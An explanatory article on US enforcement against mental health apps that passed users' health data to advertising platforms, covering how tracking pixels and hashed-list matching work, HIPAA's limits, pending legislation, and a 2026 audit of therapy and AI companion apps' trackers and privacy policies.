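# Enforcement Against Mental Health and Wellness Apps for Sharing Sensitive Data

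## How mental health apps pass on what users tell them

Mental health and wellness apps sell services such as therapy by video or text, prescriptions for anxiety and depression, mood diaries and help with drinking. They ask users about their symptoms, diagnoses, medication, suicidal thoughts and past trauma. Since 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has brought a series of cases against companies that, it alleges, passed health information to advertising platforms such as Meta, Google and Snap. State attorneys general, users and regulators abroad have brought other cases. Many of these apps fall wholly or partly outside HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which covers most care providers, health insurers and their contractors but not all health data. Enforcers have therefore relied mostly on consumer protection law. People now disclose the same information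 to LLM companions, which are chatbots built on large language models that people use as a friend, partner or therapist. It is unclear how far the existing cases apply to those products.

In the FTC's cases, apps mostly shared user data through the same ordinary advertising tools that online shops use. These tools are a problem on therapy apps because the data they send can reveal details of a user's mental health.

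### From an answer to an event

A hypothetical user, Nora, taps an advertisement for a therapy app on Instagram, and the app's website immediately opens a questionnaire. The FTC's 2023 complaint against BetterHelp, an online counseling service, lists the kind of questions she would be asked: whether she feels overwhelming sadness, grief or depression, whether she takes medication, whether she has thought she would be better off dead, and whether she has been in therapy before. The site asks for her name, email address and phone number only after she answers the last question, and then asks for a credit card.

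The questionnaire page contains a pixel, a tracker that sends another company information about what visitors do. The word originally meant an invisible one-dot image, but the FTC's definition, reprinted in The National Law Review, now covers a broad range of code embedded in web pages and emails. When the page loads, Nora's browser fetches this code from the advertising platform and runs it. The code detects actions that the app's marketing staff have chosen in advance, such as completing a form or making a payment. When one occurs, the browser sends a short record of it, called an event, directly to the platform's servers. Nora sees none of this, and Becker's Hospital Review's *FTC highlights the hidden impacts of pixel tracking in healthcare* lists that invisibility first among the agency's concerns about pixels.

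Her finished questionnaire might produce an event like this one:

| Part of the event | Nora's example | What the platform can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Event name | "QuestionnaireComplete" | What she did |
| Page address | A path ending in "/intake/depression/done" | What she wants help with |
| Time | 23:14 on a Tuesday | Which advertisement she had just tapped |
| IP address | Her home internet connection | Her rough location |
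| Cookie | A number the platform stored in her browser earlier | That this browser also logs in to Instagram |
| Hashed email address | A string of letters and digits | Which account is hers |

An app can disclose a user's answer to an advertising platform without sending the text. For example, its marketing staff can set up a separate event that fires only when a user answers yes to a question about earlier therapy. The platform learns the answer when it receives the event. The FTC alleges that BetterHelp did this with that same question.

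On a phone, a software development kit (SDK) does the same job. An SDK is ready-made code from another company that the developer builds into the app. Instead of a cookie, the event can carry the phone's advertising ID, a number that the operating system assigns so that advertisers can recognize the device. FTC staff argued in a 2024 post on the agency's technology blog that such a number is not anonymous, and pointed to the agency's case against Premom, a fertility app. Premom had promised to share only "non-identifiable data". The FTC alleged that the advertising and device identifiers Premom sent out let other companies track individual users, infer who they were and connect them with a fertility app.

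Some events never pass through the user's browser. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed against the telehealth company Hims & Hers, describes Meta's Conversions API as a direct connection between an advertiser's own server, website or app and Meta's systems. If Nora's app sends her event from its server, a tracker blocker in her browser cannot stop it, and a researcher who records her browser's traffic will not see it. SecureWorld's *The Pixel Trap* quotes a report finding that Meta's and TikTok's pixels can start sending data before a site's consent tool has time to block them.

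### How a platform recognizes a hashed address

Apps also send customer lists. Nixon Peabody's *FTC enters the conversation regarding consent for tracking technologies* (2026) summarizes privacy allegations against Hims & Hers that involve both methods. The company allegedly used tracking code that reported users' actions in real time, and uploaded lists so the platforms could match its subscribers to their profiles.

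Before uploading a list, the app normally hashes it. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, and always turns the same input into the same string. In the FTC post's example, the fictional phone number 123-456-7890 becomes 2813448ce6316cb70b38fa29c8c64130. Nobody can work backwards from that string by calculation. Companies have often concluded that hashed data is anonymous.

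A recipient that already holds a person's email address can identify that person from a hash of it. Nora gave her email address to Instagram years ago, so Meta can hash it and store the result next to her account. The therapy app converts her address to a standard form (lower case, no stray spaces), because a single capital letter would change the whole hash. It then applies the same hash function and uploads the result. The two hashes are identical, so Meta finds Nora by looking up the uploaded hash in its own table, without having to reverse the function.

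The platforms describe the process similarly. Facebook (2016) told advertisers that it computed the hash of every user in advance and compared uploaded lists with the results. Meta still compares uploads with its own hashed data, and accepts phone numbers, names, dates of birth and advertising IDs as well as email addresses. Google's *About the customer matching process* describes matching postal addresses using a hashed name and an unhashed country and zip code. The FTC alleges that Facebook matched over 4 million of the more than 7 million email addresses that BetterHelp uploaded in 2017 and 2018.

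Hashing hides the list from a thief who intercepts it, and the FTC accepted in its BetterHelp complaint that this was the purpose. Even against a thief, though, hashing gives little protection to identifiers that come from a small set. There are at most ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that tries a billion a second can hash them all in ten seconds and find the match.

Facebook also assured advertisers that it deleted the uploaded hashes after matching and did not know whether the matched people were an advertiser's customers or only prospects. These assurances do little to protect Nora. Facebook kept the list of matched accounts, which is what the advertiser wanted, and even a therapy service's prospects are people thinking about therapy.

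### Why an email address can be health information

The FTC argued that BetterHelp collected email addresses only from people who had taken steps to get counseling through it. Anyone who received an address from BetterHelp and knew its source would learn that its owner was seeking or receiving mental health treatment. Much of the FTC's legal theory rests on this reasoning, under which a company can disclose health information without sharing a single questionnaire answer. The FTC's *Decision and Order* in the case adopts the theory by defining "Treatment Information" to include the mere creation of an account, a response to a questionnaire, and anything a company infers from either.

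The inference is strong for a service that does one thing, but weakens as the service broadens. Some people fill in a therapy questionnaire out of curiosity or for a relative, and an account with a sleep or meditation app reveals little about anyone's psychiatric history. The inference is stronger and more intrusive when a brand serves a narrow group. An address from BetterHelp's Pride Counseling suggests that the user wants therapy and is gay, bisexual or transgender. The definition comes from a settlement, so no court tested it in that case.

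### What the app buys with the data, and what users may lose

The platform stores the matched accounts as a custom audience, which the app can target with advertisements or exclude from them. If Nora stops at the credit card page, the app can show her reminders on Instagram. If she pays, it can stop spending money on advertisements to her. The app can also ask for a lookalike audience. Meta offers advertisers an audience of their customers or visitors "or people similar to them". The platform builds this audience by identifying traits that people on the list share and finding other users who have them. A man who has never opened the app may then see advertisements for therapy because he resembles people who sought it.

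Apps pass on what users tell them because it makes new customers cheaper to find. According to the complaint against BetterHelp, the company spent $10 million to $20 million on Facebook advertising in 2020, and by 2021 those ads were bringing in 30,000 to 40,000 new paying users a quarter. If the budget stayed about the same, each new user cost roughly $60 to $170. The service charged $60 to $90 a week, so three weeks of fees would cover that cost.

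Companies also use events to measure how well their advertisements work. When Nora pays, the payment event lets the marketing staff trace her to one advertisement and spend more on it. Trackers also provide analytics, such as charts of where visitors give up, that a small company would otherwise have to build or buy. An FTC release on the telehealth company Cerebral lists advertising and data analytics among the services that site owners get in return for the data. Facebook benefits too, because its standard terms, quoted in the BetterHelp complaint, let it use event data for research and to improve its own products.

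The BetterHelp complaint alleges that unauthorized disclosure is likely to cause stigma, embarrassment and emotional distress, and that exposure may affect a person's chances of getting or keeping a job, housing, or health or disability insurance. It does not identify a user who lost a job or a policy because Facebook knew about her therapy. It has firmer evidence that users paid a price that, the FTC says, included a premium for privacy they did not get, and that many were angry when the press reported the sharing in 2020. One objected to "ads targeting my mental health 'weakness.'" Loss of trust in care is harder to measure. When the FTC announced the case, its consumer protection director, Samuel Levine, said that people who reach out for help do so "in a moment of vulnerability". Someone who expects her answers to reach an advertiser may leave the question about suicide blank or close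 the page.

### What a complaint, a settlement and a judgment establish

The FTC's main tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), a practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The agency can demand documents and testimony, and then bring a case before its own administrative judge or in federal court.

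State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection statutes, alone or alongside the FTC. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Hims & Hers for Charging Consumers Without Consent* (2026) describes a joint suit in which Utah relies on its Consumer Sales Practices Act. The states can add remedies; in that suit, the FTC seeks an injunction and monetary relief, while Utah and California also seek civil penalties.

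The FTC may issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law, but everything in the complaint remains an allegation. Hims & Hers, for example, calls the claims against it "baseless", according to *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices* (Hughes, 2026).

Most companies settle, and a settlement is not a finding about their past conduct. In a consent order, the company accepts duties, usually without admitting wrongdoing. In its order, BetterHelp "neither admits nor denies" the allegations. The FTC puts the proposed order out for public comment, normally for 30 days, and then decides whether to make it final. BetterHelp's order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, according to the FTC's *BetterHelp, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023). A final order has the force of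 law for the company's future conduct, and in 2023 each violation could cost up to $50,120. When the parties settle in federal court, a judge must approve and sign the order before it binds anyone.

In a contested case, a judge, a jury or the Commission itself weighs the evidence and decides what the company did and whether it was illegal, subject to appeal. If the Commission decides in a litigated administrative case that a practice is unfair or deceptive, and issues a final order, it can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing. It cannot use a consent order this way.

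The FTC's series of cases against health apps began in 2021 with Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app. *FTC and States Sue Hims & Hers Over Privacy*, by Miliambro, Maniscalco and Batlle, covers the cases from GoodRx, a prescription discount company, onward. The Markup's *Pixel Hunt*, a series of investigations into Meta's pixel, covers the order against Monument, an alcohol treatment company. Every company in the table except Hims & Hers settled.

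| Date | Company | Enforcer | Alleged conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Flo Health | FTC | Shared users' health data with Facebook, Google and others despite privacy promises | Consent order, final in June 2021; no payment |
| February 2023 | GoodRx | FTC | Shared health conditions and prescriptions with Facebook, Google and other advertisers | $1.5 million penalty; ban on sharing health data for advertising (Miliambro and colleagues) |
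| March 2023 | BetterHelp | FTC | Shared email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire answers with four platforms | $7.8 million for refunds; advertising ban; final in July 2023 |
| May 2023 | Premom | FTC | Shared device and advertising identifiers that tied users to a fertility app | $100,000 penalty; ban on sharing health data for advertising |
| April 2024 | Monument | FTC | Disclosed users' information to advertisers | Ban on such disclosure (The Markup) |
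| April 2024 | Cerebral | FTC | Sent data on nearly 3.2 million people to LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok and others; made canceling hard | Nearly $5.1 million for refunds; $10 million penalty, suspended after $2 million; ban on most advertising uses |
| July 2026 | Hims & Hers | FTC (2026), Utah and California; five more states from November | Shared health information with Meta, Snap and others; misleading billing | Pending; the company denies the claims |

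## Deciding whether HIPAA protects the data

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces HIPAA, but it brought none of the cases in the table above. Whether HIPAA protects health data depends partly on who holds it. For example, health law scholar Gary Liu writes in the Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* that HIPAA protects the list of prescriptions a pharmacy keeps, but not the same list in the discount app where the customer found a coupon.

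This boundary comes from the law's original purpose. Congress passed HIPAA in 1996 largely to help people keep their health insurance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, one part of the act was also meant to cut costs by moving the health system to standard electronic transactions. The same part required HHS to write privacy standards if Congress did not pass a privacy law in time. Those standards apply to the organizations that take part in these transactions and to their contractors.

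HIPAA protects what a user tells an app only if the company is a "covered entity" or works for one, and only if the data counts as "protected health information".

### Which companies HIPAA binds

HHS recognizes three kinds of covered entity: health plans, such as insurers and Medicare; clearinghouses, which convert health data between standard and nonstandard formats; and care providers, such as doctors, psychologists and clinics. A provider is covered only if it sends information electronically as part of a transaction for which HHS has set a standard. These transactions include insurance claims, checks on a patient's eligibility and requests to authorize a referral, according to Psychiatric News' *Brief HIPAA Glossary*.

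A therapist who bills an insurer online is thus a covered entity, while one who takes only card payments and never sends a standard transaction is not. A provider also becomes a covered entity when a billing service sends electronic claims on its behalf, according to HHS commentary reprinted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*.

Few mental health apps are health plans or clearinghouses, so whether HIPAA applies usually depends on whether the company, or anyone acting for it, deals electronically with insurers. It doesn't depend on how clinical the app looks or whether its website displays a HIPAA seal, as BetterHelp's did.

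A company that is not a covered entity may still be a business associate, meaning a contractor that handles protected health information for a covered entity. *Are You a Covered Entity?*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), gives the example of a firm that processes claims for a health plan. The two companies must sign a contract that limits what the contractor may do with the data, and the contractor is directly liable for breaking some of the HIPAA rules. Whether a company is a business associate depends on the work it does, not on whether it has signed such a contract.

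### Which information HIPAA protects

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas set out the two parts of the statute's definition in its *Opinion & Order* (2024) on HHS's tracking guidance. The information must relate to a person's past, present or future health, to their care, or to payment for it. It must also identify the person, or give a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to identify them. A diagnosis that can't be linked to anyone doesn't meet the definition, and neither does a list of a clinic's job applicants.

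HHS reads the definition broadly. Under its guidance on tracking technologies, identifiable information that a covered entity collects through its website or app is generally protected even if the person is not yet a patient. If Nora's therapy app were a covered provider, her questionnaire answers and email address would be protected before she reached the credit card page.

### What HIPAA forbids and who enforces it

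A covered entity may disclose protected health information only where HHS's Privacy Rule allows it. The entity can disclose the information for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking the patient. To send it to an advertising platform for marketing, the entity needs the patient's authorization, a signed document that specifies the information, the recipient and the purpose.

Under the tracking guidance, neither a cookie banner nor a line in a privacy policy counts as an authorization. A tracker company's promise to remove health information after receiving it is not enough either. A provider can use a tracker company as a business associate, for example to analyze how patients use its website, if the company signs the required contract. If the company refuses, the provider can hire an intermediary that will sign, and have it remove identifying details before passing the data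 to the tracker company.

HIPAA is stricter here than deception law, because a covered provider that announced it was sending patients' answers to Meta for advertising would still violate HIPAA.

When a provider discloses protected information to a tracker company without permission or a contract, HHS presumes a breach. The provider must notify the patients, HHS and in some cases the press, unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. HHS's Office for Civil Rights investigates these reports and patients' complaints, and can settle or impose penalties. State attorneys general can also sue under HIPAA, but patients cannot.

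Payments in HIPAA cases can be small. HHS concluded that MMG Fusion, a business associate, had potentially violated HIPAA in several ways, including by disclosing the information of about 15 million people. The company paid $10,000, after HHS considered its finances, and accepted three years of monitoring.

The Privacy Rule gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which are notes a mental health professional takes on what a client said in a counseling session and keeps separate from the rest of the medical record. A provider usually needs the client's authorization to disclose them, even for purposes like payment, for which ordinary records can be disclosed without it. Exceptions include serious and imminent threats.

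HIPAA's extra protection for psychotherapy notes excludes diagnoses, symptoms, treatment plans, prescriptions, test results and session times. It also does not cover notes that a therapist files in the main record. On an app, most disclosures of distress are questionnaire answers, mood scores and messages that the user typed. Because a therapist did not write them, they would normally get only HIPAA's ordinary protection, and only if HIPAA applies to the company.

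### Four apps

| App | Does HIPAA protect what the user enters? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic's own depression app | Yes, if the clinic bills insurers electronically | The clinic takes only direct payment and sends no standard transactions |
| A platform that connects users with licensed therapists | Depends on billing, and on whom the platform collects the data for | The platform or its therapists begin to bill insurers |
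| A self-guided mood tracker | No | A clinic or health plan offers it to patients |
| An LLM companion used alone | No | A covered provider supplies it as part of care |

HHS's guidance gives the example of a clinic's diabetes app, in which patients record their glucose levels and insulin doses. If the app sends a tracking company information about that use along with a device ID, the clinic has disclosed protected health information. The same reasoning applies to a clinic's app that records mood.

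The therapy platform is the hardest case. If Nora's therapist bills her insurer through the platform, the therapist is a covered provider, and the platform is at least a business associate because it stores her messages and books her sessions on the therapist's behalf. If Nora instead pays by card and nobody contacts an insurer, HIPAA may bind neither of them, although the therapist still has a professional duty of confidentiality. HIPAA may also bind some of a platform's therapists, because they bill insurers for other clients, but not the rest. Nora completes her intake questionnaire before she has a therapist, so the platform could argue that it collected those answers for itself.

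According to HHS's guidance, HIPAA does not protect information that people enter into an app like the mood tracker, which no covered entity or business associate offers. This is true wherever the information came from. If a user copies a diagnosis from her hospital record into the app, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but not the copy in the app. Other laws may apply, including the FTC Act and the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule.

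HIPAA does not protect conversations with a typical LLM companion either, because the company behind it employs no clinicians, bills no insurers and works for no clinic. Users may confide more in the companion than in any therapist, but HIPAA coverage does not depend on how closely a conversation resembles therapy. If a hospital hired the same company to provide a chatbot for its patients, the company would become a business associate and HIPAA would protect those transcripts, but not those from the companion app, even if both ran on the same model.

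### Cerebral's breach report

HIPAA has long allowed for companies that combine health care with other business. HHS commentary reprinted in Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations* calls them hybrid entities, such as a corporation outside health care that runs a clinic for its staff, or an insurer that sells health policies alongside other kinds. The privacy rules apply to the health care part of the business.

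Within a single health company, the answer can also change as a user moves through the site. Cerebral, which offers therapy and psychiatric medication online, showed this in its *Notice of HIPAA Privacy Breach* (2023). The company had used trackers from Google, Meta, TikTok and others since it began operating in October 2019. On January 3, 2023, after a review, it determined that it had disclosed information that "may be regulated" as protected health information without the assurances HIPAA requires. The notice sorts users by how far they had gone:

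| What the person did | What Cerebral may have disclosed | Strength of the case that HIPAA protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public page | Not included in the notice | Weak: the visit does not show why the person came |
| Created an account | Name, email address, phone number, date of birth, IP address | Good under HHS's guidance, though the person may never have become a patient |
| Began the mental health self-assessment | The above, plus answers and the service chosen | Strong: the answers describe the person's own health |
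| Bought a subscription | The above, plus appointments, treatment, insurance details and co-pays | Strongest: these are records of care and payment |

Cerebral did not rank its users' claims, so the ratings in the last column are inferences from the definition. It notified everyone who had created an account, "out of an abundance of caution". The insurance details may explain why Cerebral treated itself as subject to HIPAA when a service that takes only card payments might not.

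*Not-So-Cerebral Sharing of Mental Health Data Hits Millions* (McGee, 2023) reports that Cerebral notified HHS on March 1, 2023. The notice advised users that they could prevent tracking by blocking cookies or using a browser's "incognito" mode. That advice overstates what users can do, because a private window does not stop a website from sharing an email address that a user enters on the site.

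HHS opened an investigation of Cerebral, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cerebral Disables Tracking Tools That Shared Mental Health Data* (2023). Monument, the alcohol treatment company, also reported itself to HHS that year. As of August 2025, neither company was named in *Resolution Agreements*, HHS's list of HIPAA settlements and penalties, although some entries do not name the company involved. No title on the list mentions trackers. The FTC obtained money from Cerebral in its 2024 case.

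### The tracking guidance and the Texas ruling

HHS first published its guidance on trackers in December 2022. Its most disputed passage concerned public web pages, which anyone can read without logging in. HHS said a hospital could be disclosing protected health information when a tracker connected a visitor's IP address with a visit to a page about a particular condition or provider.

The American Hospital Association and three other plaintiffs sued HHS over the guidance in November 2023. In March 2024, days before its brief was due, HHS revised the guidance so that whether HIPAA protected data about a visit to a web page depended on why the person had visited. Under the revision, a patient who reads a hospital's list of cancer services to get a second opinion on his brain tumor discloses information about his health, but a student who reads the same page for a term paper does not.

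Under the revision, a hospital cannot tell which visits it must protect, because the tracker sends the same kind of record for the student and the patient. In *American Hospital Association v. Becerra*, decided on June 20, 2024, Judge Mark Pittman ruled for the hospitals on this point. HHS had argued that common sense suggests some visitors to such pages are looking up their own conditions. Pittman said he would not disagree even if HHS had said most of them were. But he reasoned that the statute covers information that relates to a person's health, and that Congress could have added information that "might" relate to it but did not.

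The judge also held that the combination did not identify anyone. This ground is less convincing, because an IP address can often identify a visitor, especially alongside a platform's cookie. His main answer was that the data still could not show that this visitor had the condition, which largely repeats his point about motive.

The ruling matters less to therapy apps than to hospitals with large public websites. The judge wrote that the Privacy Rule would apply if a covered provider used a web page to ask visitors why they had come. Intake questionnaires do nearly that, with questions about whether the user is depressed or has thought about suicide. The court's *Final Judgment* (2024) also left the rest of the guidance in force, including the parts on patient portals, appointment forms, symptom checkers and providers' own apps.

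The decision is in some tension with the FTC's argument that an email address from BetterHelp reveals that its owner is seeking therapy, since both involve an inference from what someone did online. But the ruling does not defeat the FTC's theory, because giving a therapy service an email address is stronger evidence than reading a page, and the FTC was applying a different statute.

HHS appealed, then asked to dismiss the appeal ten days later, according to LexBlog's *Shortly After Its Online Tracking Technologies Bulletin Is Declared Unlawful* (2024). It could have rewritten the passage or proposed a formal rule. In July 2026, HHS still said on its website that it was "evaluating its next steps".

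Bloomberg Government's *Lawsuits, HHS Pressure Drive Drop in Pixel Use on Health Sites* (2025) reported that most providers had removed trackers from their password-protected portals anyway, because they feared lawsuits as well as regulators. In 2021, more than 98% of US hospitals and health systems used trackers on their websites.

### Proposals to protect data in apps

A new federal rule will make it easier to move records out of HIPAA's protection. In November 2026 HHS issued a revised Privacy Rule. According to Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, it requires free transfers of patients' electronic records to personal health apps. It also halves the time providers have to answer a request for records, to 15 days. Providers must comply by July 19, 2027, according to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*. Congress sets the list of covered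 entities, so an independent app does not become one by receiving a psychiatric record.

The main proposal to close the gap is the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, S. 3097, which Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and physician, introduced in November 2025. According to Liu's summary, the bill would protect identifiable information about health whether or not a doctor or insurer ever held it. It would also cover location data showing that a phone was in an addiction clinic for an hour. Under that definition, a companion app's record of a conversation about suicidal thoughts would probably qualify.

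Companies would need written permission to sell health data or use it for marketing. Users could see, correct and move their data, and have it deleted within 30 days. HHS and the FTC would enforce the law, and users could not sue under it. Stronger state health privacy statutes would remain in force.

In the Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Introduces Bill to Protect Americans' Private Health Data*, Cassidy argues for the bill because people now use health tools outside the doctor's office, where HIPAA does not protect them. A general rule would also let enforcers act without finding a broken promise in each company's privacy policy.

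Liu's main objection is that the bill leaves most of the rules to HHS and the FTC, which would have 18 months to write them. Companies could then challenge the rules in court. He points to HHS's 2024 rule on reproductive health records, which a Texas judge struck down in 2025. The bill would give HHS clearer authority than it had then, but Liu expects agencies that fear lawsuits to write narrow rules that copy HIPAA. Those rules might protect a fertility diary no better than a step count. The same concern applies to a record of suicidal thoughts.

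The Senate health committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0 on July 30, 2026, and sent a rewritten version to the full Senate on August 4, according to Paubox's *Senate committee advances privacy bill for non-HIPAA health data*. The new text requires HHS to write rules on how much health information companies may use to train and run AI models, as the health data company Sahha explains in *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*. It also drops a requirement to tell app users that HIPAA does not protect their data. That notice would have cost companies little and addressed a common misunderstanding. As of early September, the full Senate had not voted on the bill, which will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

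Other lawmakers have proposed a narrower ban on selling health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*). Its value for users of LLM companions would depend on how it defines a sale. In most of the FTC's cases, the companies allegedly gave data to advertising platforms to use the platforms' services, and a ban limited to sales for money would not cover that exchange.

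## Finding out what an app shares

When HIPAA does not apply, a case against an app often depends on whether the company shared data it had promised to keep private. A regulator can find out by demanding the company's internal records. Researchers and journalists can't demand records, but they can test the app, because many trackers run on the user's phone or browser.

*What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 Android apps for therapy and life coaching with their privacy policies. The policies named only 19 (15%) of the 127 trackers found in the apps' code. This is good evidence that the policies are incomplete, but much weaker evidence that the apps send health information to advertisers, because the study did not establish what the trackers sent.

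### How an audit works

An auditor can download an Android app's package file, open it, and examine the code without running it, which is called static analysis. Georgiou and colleagues used one program that compares the names of an app's components with a list of 432 known trackers. A second program extracted the permissions each app declares, such as access to the camera or microphone.

The trackers in an app's code can differ from those it contacts when it runs. Nguyen, Richter and colleagues (2020) tested seven mental health apps for Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that reviews products. Sanity & Self, a self-help app, contained Google's advertising tool AdMob, but the testers did not see the app contact it. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, found only two Google trackers in the chatbot Wysa, but when the testers ran Wysa, it also sent data to Facebook and to Branch,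 a marketing company.

An auditor can see what an app does by running it and intercepting its traffic. Apps encrypt what they send, so the auditor routes the phone's connection through a computer that poses as the destination, decrypts each message, copies it and passes it on. The phone must trust a digital certificate supplied by the auditor, which is a file used to verify a server's identity. Many apps block this method by accepting only one certificate, a security measure called certificate pinning. The auditor can sometimes alter the app to remove the check, but Wysa, for example, contains software that detects a common tool for doing this and shuts the app down.

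When decryption fails, the auditor can still record which servers the app contacts, because the app normally sends the server's name unencrypted when it opens a connection. Suppose Nora's therapy app contacts Facebook as she finishes her questionnaire. The auditor would not know whether the message contained her answers, her phone's advertising ID or only a notice that the app was open.

An auditor who can read an app's traffic can trace what users type by entering a canary phrase, a distinctive string that would not appear by chance. Georgiou and colleagues typed "PURPLE-CANARY-1234" into the apps. If the phrase turns up in a message to an advertising company, the app has passed on what the user typed. Not finding the phrase is weaker evidence, because an app can reveal an answer through an event that doesn't contain the text, as BetterHelp allegedly did.

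The last step is to compare the findings with the privacy policy. Georgiou and colleagues had two language models extract what each policy disclosed, and two of the researchers labeled the same policies by hand. The models' labels differed from the researchers' final labels in 7 of 240 cases, too few to affect the main results.

None of these methods can follow data past the first server that receives it. An auditor cannot see what an app's own server forwards to other companies, so a test that finds no sharing does not prove that there is none. Consumer Reports' 2021 article *Mental Health Apps Aren't All As Private As You May Think* describes tests of 7 Cups, an emotional support app, that found no sign of data sharing even though the app's policy said the company shared data with others. The article notes that much sharing happens between companies' own computers.

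### The 2026 study of 25 apps

Georgiou and colleagues searched Google Play for terms such as "therapy" and "emotional wellness" and kept apps with at least 10,000 downloads. The 25 apps include AI companions such as Replika, meditation apps such as Headspace, mood diaries, and services that connect users with therapists. The researchers collected the apps and policies in July 2026 and recorded traffic on a Samsung phone between July 31 and August 5. Five apps required a code from a clinic, employer or other organization, so the researchers could fully use only 20.

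Every app contained at least one tracker. Only Limbic, a chatbot that assesses patients before they see a clinician, had a policy that named all its trackers, and 13 policies named none. Talkie, an app for role-play with AI characters, had 21 unnamed trackers, the most of any app. Overall, the policies named 15% of the trackers, and excluding Talkie would raise that share only to 18%.

The trackers differ in purpose, though. The two most common were Google products. Firebase, a set of tools for analytics and app development, was in 19 apps, and Crashlytics, which reports crashes, was in 18. A developer may need such tools just to find out why the app freezes. The total also counts some products of the same company separately, such as Facebook's login and sharing tools, which each appeared in nine apps.

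The traffic recordings give a better idea of how many apps deal with advertising companies. Of the 20 apps, 14 contacted at least one tracking service involved in advertising or attribution, which means working out which advertisement led to a download or purchase. The researchers recorded 77 pairs of an app and a tracking service it contacted, and 32 of these involved advertising or attribution. Talkie alone accounted for 11 of the 32.

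Even a crash-reporting service can receive identifying data. In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues saw the app Sanity & Self send Crashlytics the phone's advertising ID and its Android ID, a more persistent identifier. Google advises developers not to link the two without explicit consent. Users can reset the advertising ID to limit tracking, but a company that also has the Android ID can link the new advertising ID to the old one.

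The table shows eight of the apps. The last column counts the advertising and attribution services that the app contacted during the tests.

| App | What it offers | Trackers in the code | Named in the policy | Advertising and attribution services contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | Role-play with AI characters | 21 | 0 | 11 |
| Aura | Meditation, sleep stories and coaching | 11 | 1 | 4 |
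| Happify | Self-guided courses | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Replika | AI companion | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| MindDoc | Mood tracking and courses | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Rocky | AI life coaching | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wysa | Therapy chatbot | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Youper | Therapy chatbot | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Four apps reassured new users about privacy. Wysa described users' nicknames as "private", Youper called conversations "private and safe", and Happify promised that answers would "remain completely confidential". Aura made the strongest promise, that answers were "private and will not be shared".

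Aura is the best lead of the four for an investigator, because it made an explicit promise and also contacted AdMob, Facebook, Branch and AppsFlyer, another attribution company. But the promise was about users' answers, and the study does not show that any answer reached those companies. A regulator could find out by demanding a list of the events Aura had set up and the data attached to each.

Of the 20 apps, 9 asked about mental health before users created an account. Georgiou and colleagues object that these apps collect sensitive data before people can review how the company will store or share it. Google Play links to each app's privacy policy, so users could read it before installing the app, but few people do this when choosing a mood diary. The researchers did not test which actions triggered which trackers, so they can't say whether any tracker was active during those questions.

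The study also compared the apps' permissions with their policies and found that, of the 21 apps that declared access to the camera or microphone, 11 had policies that omitted at least one of the two. The developers' replies suggest that some of these omissions were harmless. Limbic said that its microphone permission came with another company's customer support tool and that the app never used it. The developer of Noah, an AI therapy app, said that the app did not use the camera. The developer of Hapday, a life-coaching app, accepted the criticism of its policy and added the names of the app's analytics services and AI providers on November 18, 2026.

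### What happened to users' messages

Talkie has more than 10 million downloads, and its free version shows advertisements. It contacted eight advertising networks, including those of TikTok and the game software company Unity, probably because apps often offer their advertising space to several networks at once. Talkie's policy named none of them.

The researchers decrypted Talkie's traffic and found the canary phrase in messages to Talkie's own servers. They do not report finding it in any message to an advertising network, though the networks may well have learned that a particular phone had Talkie installed. This would reveal less about the phone's owner than having a therapy service's app installed, because many people use Talkie for entertainment.

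The canary test was inconclusive for most of the other chatbots. The researchers typed the phrase into 12 apps but could read the traffic of only 5. In all five, the phrase went to the app's own servers, which is necessary for a chatbot to reply. In the whole study, the researchers could not decrypt the traffic of 12 of the 20 usable apps, so they know which servers those apps contacted but not what they sent.

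Rocky was the clearest example of an app sending message text to an outside company. To read its coaching messages aloud, the app sends the text of each one directly from the user's phone to Polly, Amazon's speech service. It then stores the audio with Amazon, under a file name that includes the spoken sentence. Rocky's policy mentions neither Amazon nor speech synthesis.

Rocky sends Amazon the AI coach's messages, not the user's, to be turned into speech. But a coach's reply often repeats what the user has disclosed. If it said "I'm sorry the panic attacks have come back", Amazon would receive that sentence. Nothing in the study suggests that Amazon used the text for advertising. Rocky did not disclose that Amazon receives conversation text, which is a different problem from the one in the FTC's advertising cases.

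Rocky's app also had a security flaw: it contained a permanent, password-like key to the company's Amazon account, which anyone who took the app apart could find. The researchers did not use the key and reported it to Rocky on November 15, 2026. Their scanning program had given Rocky a security score of 56 out of 100, tied for the highest of the 25, so a good automated score is poor evidence that an app is safe.

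Companies that run AI models may receive far more data than trackers do, because the app has to send them the user's message to get a reply. Auditors have difficulty seeing this transfer because it often goes through the app's own server. When it does, the policies are the main evidence. Of the 25 policies, 14 mentioned processing by outside AI companies. Only five of those named the companies, and the other nine used phrases such as "AI services".

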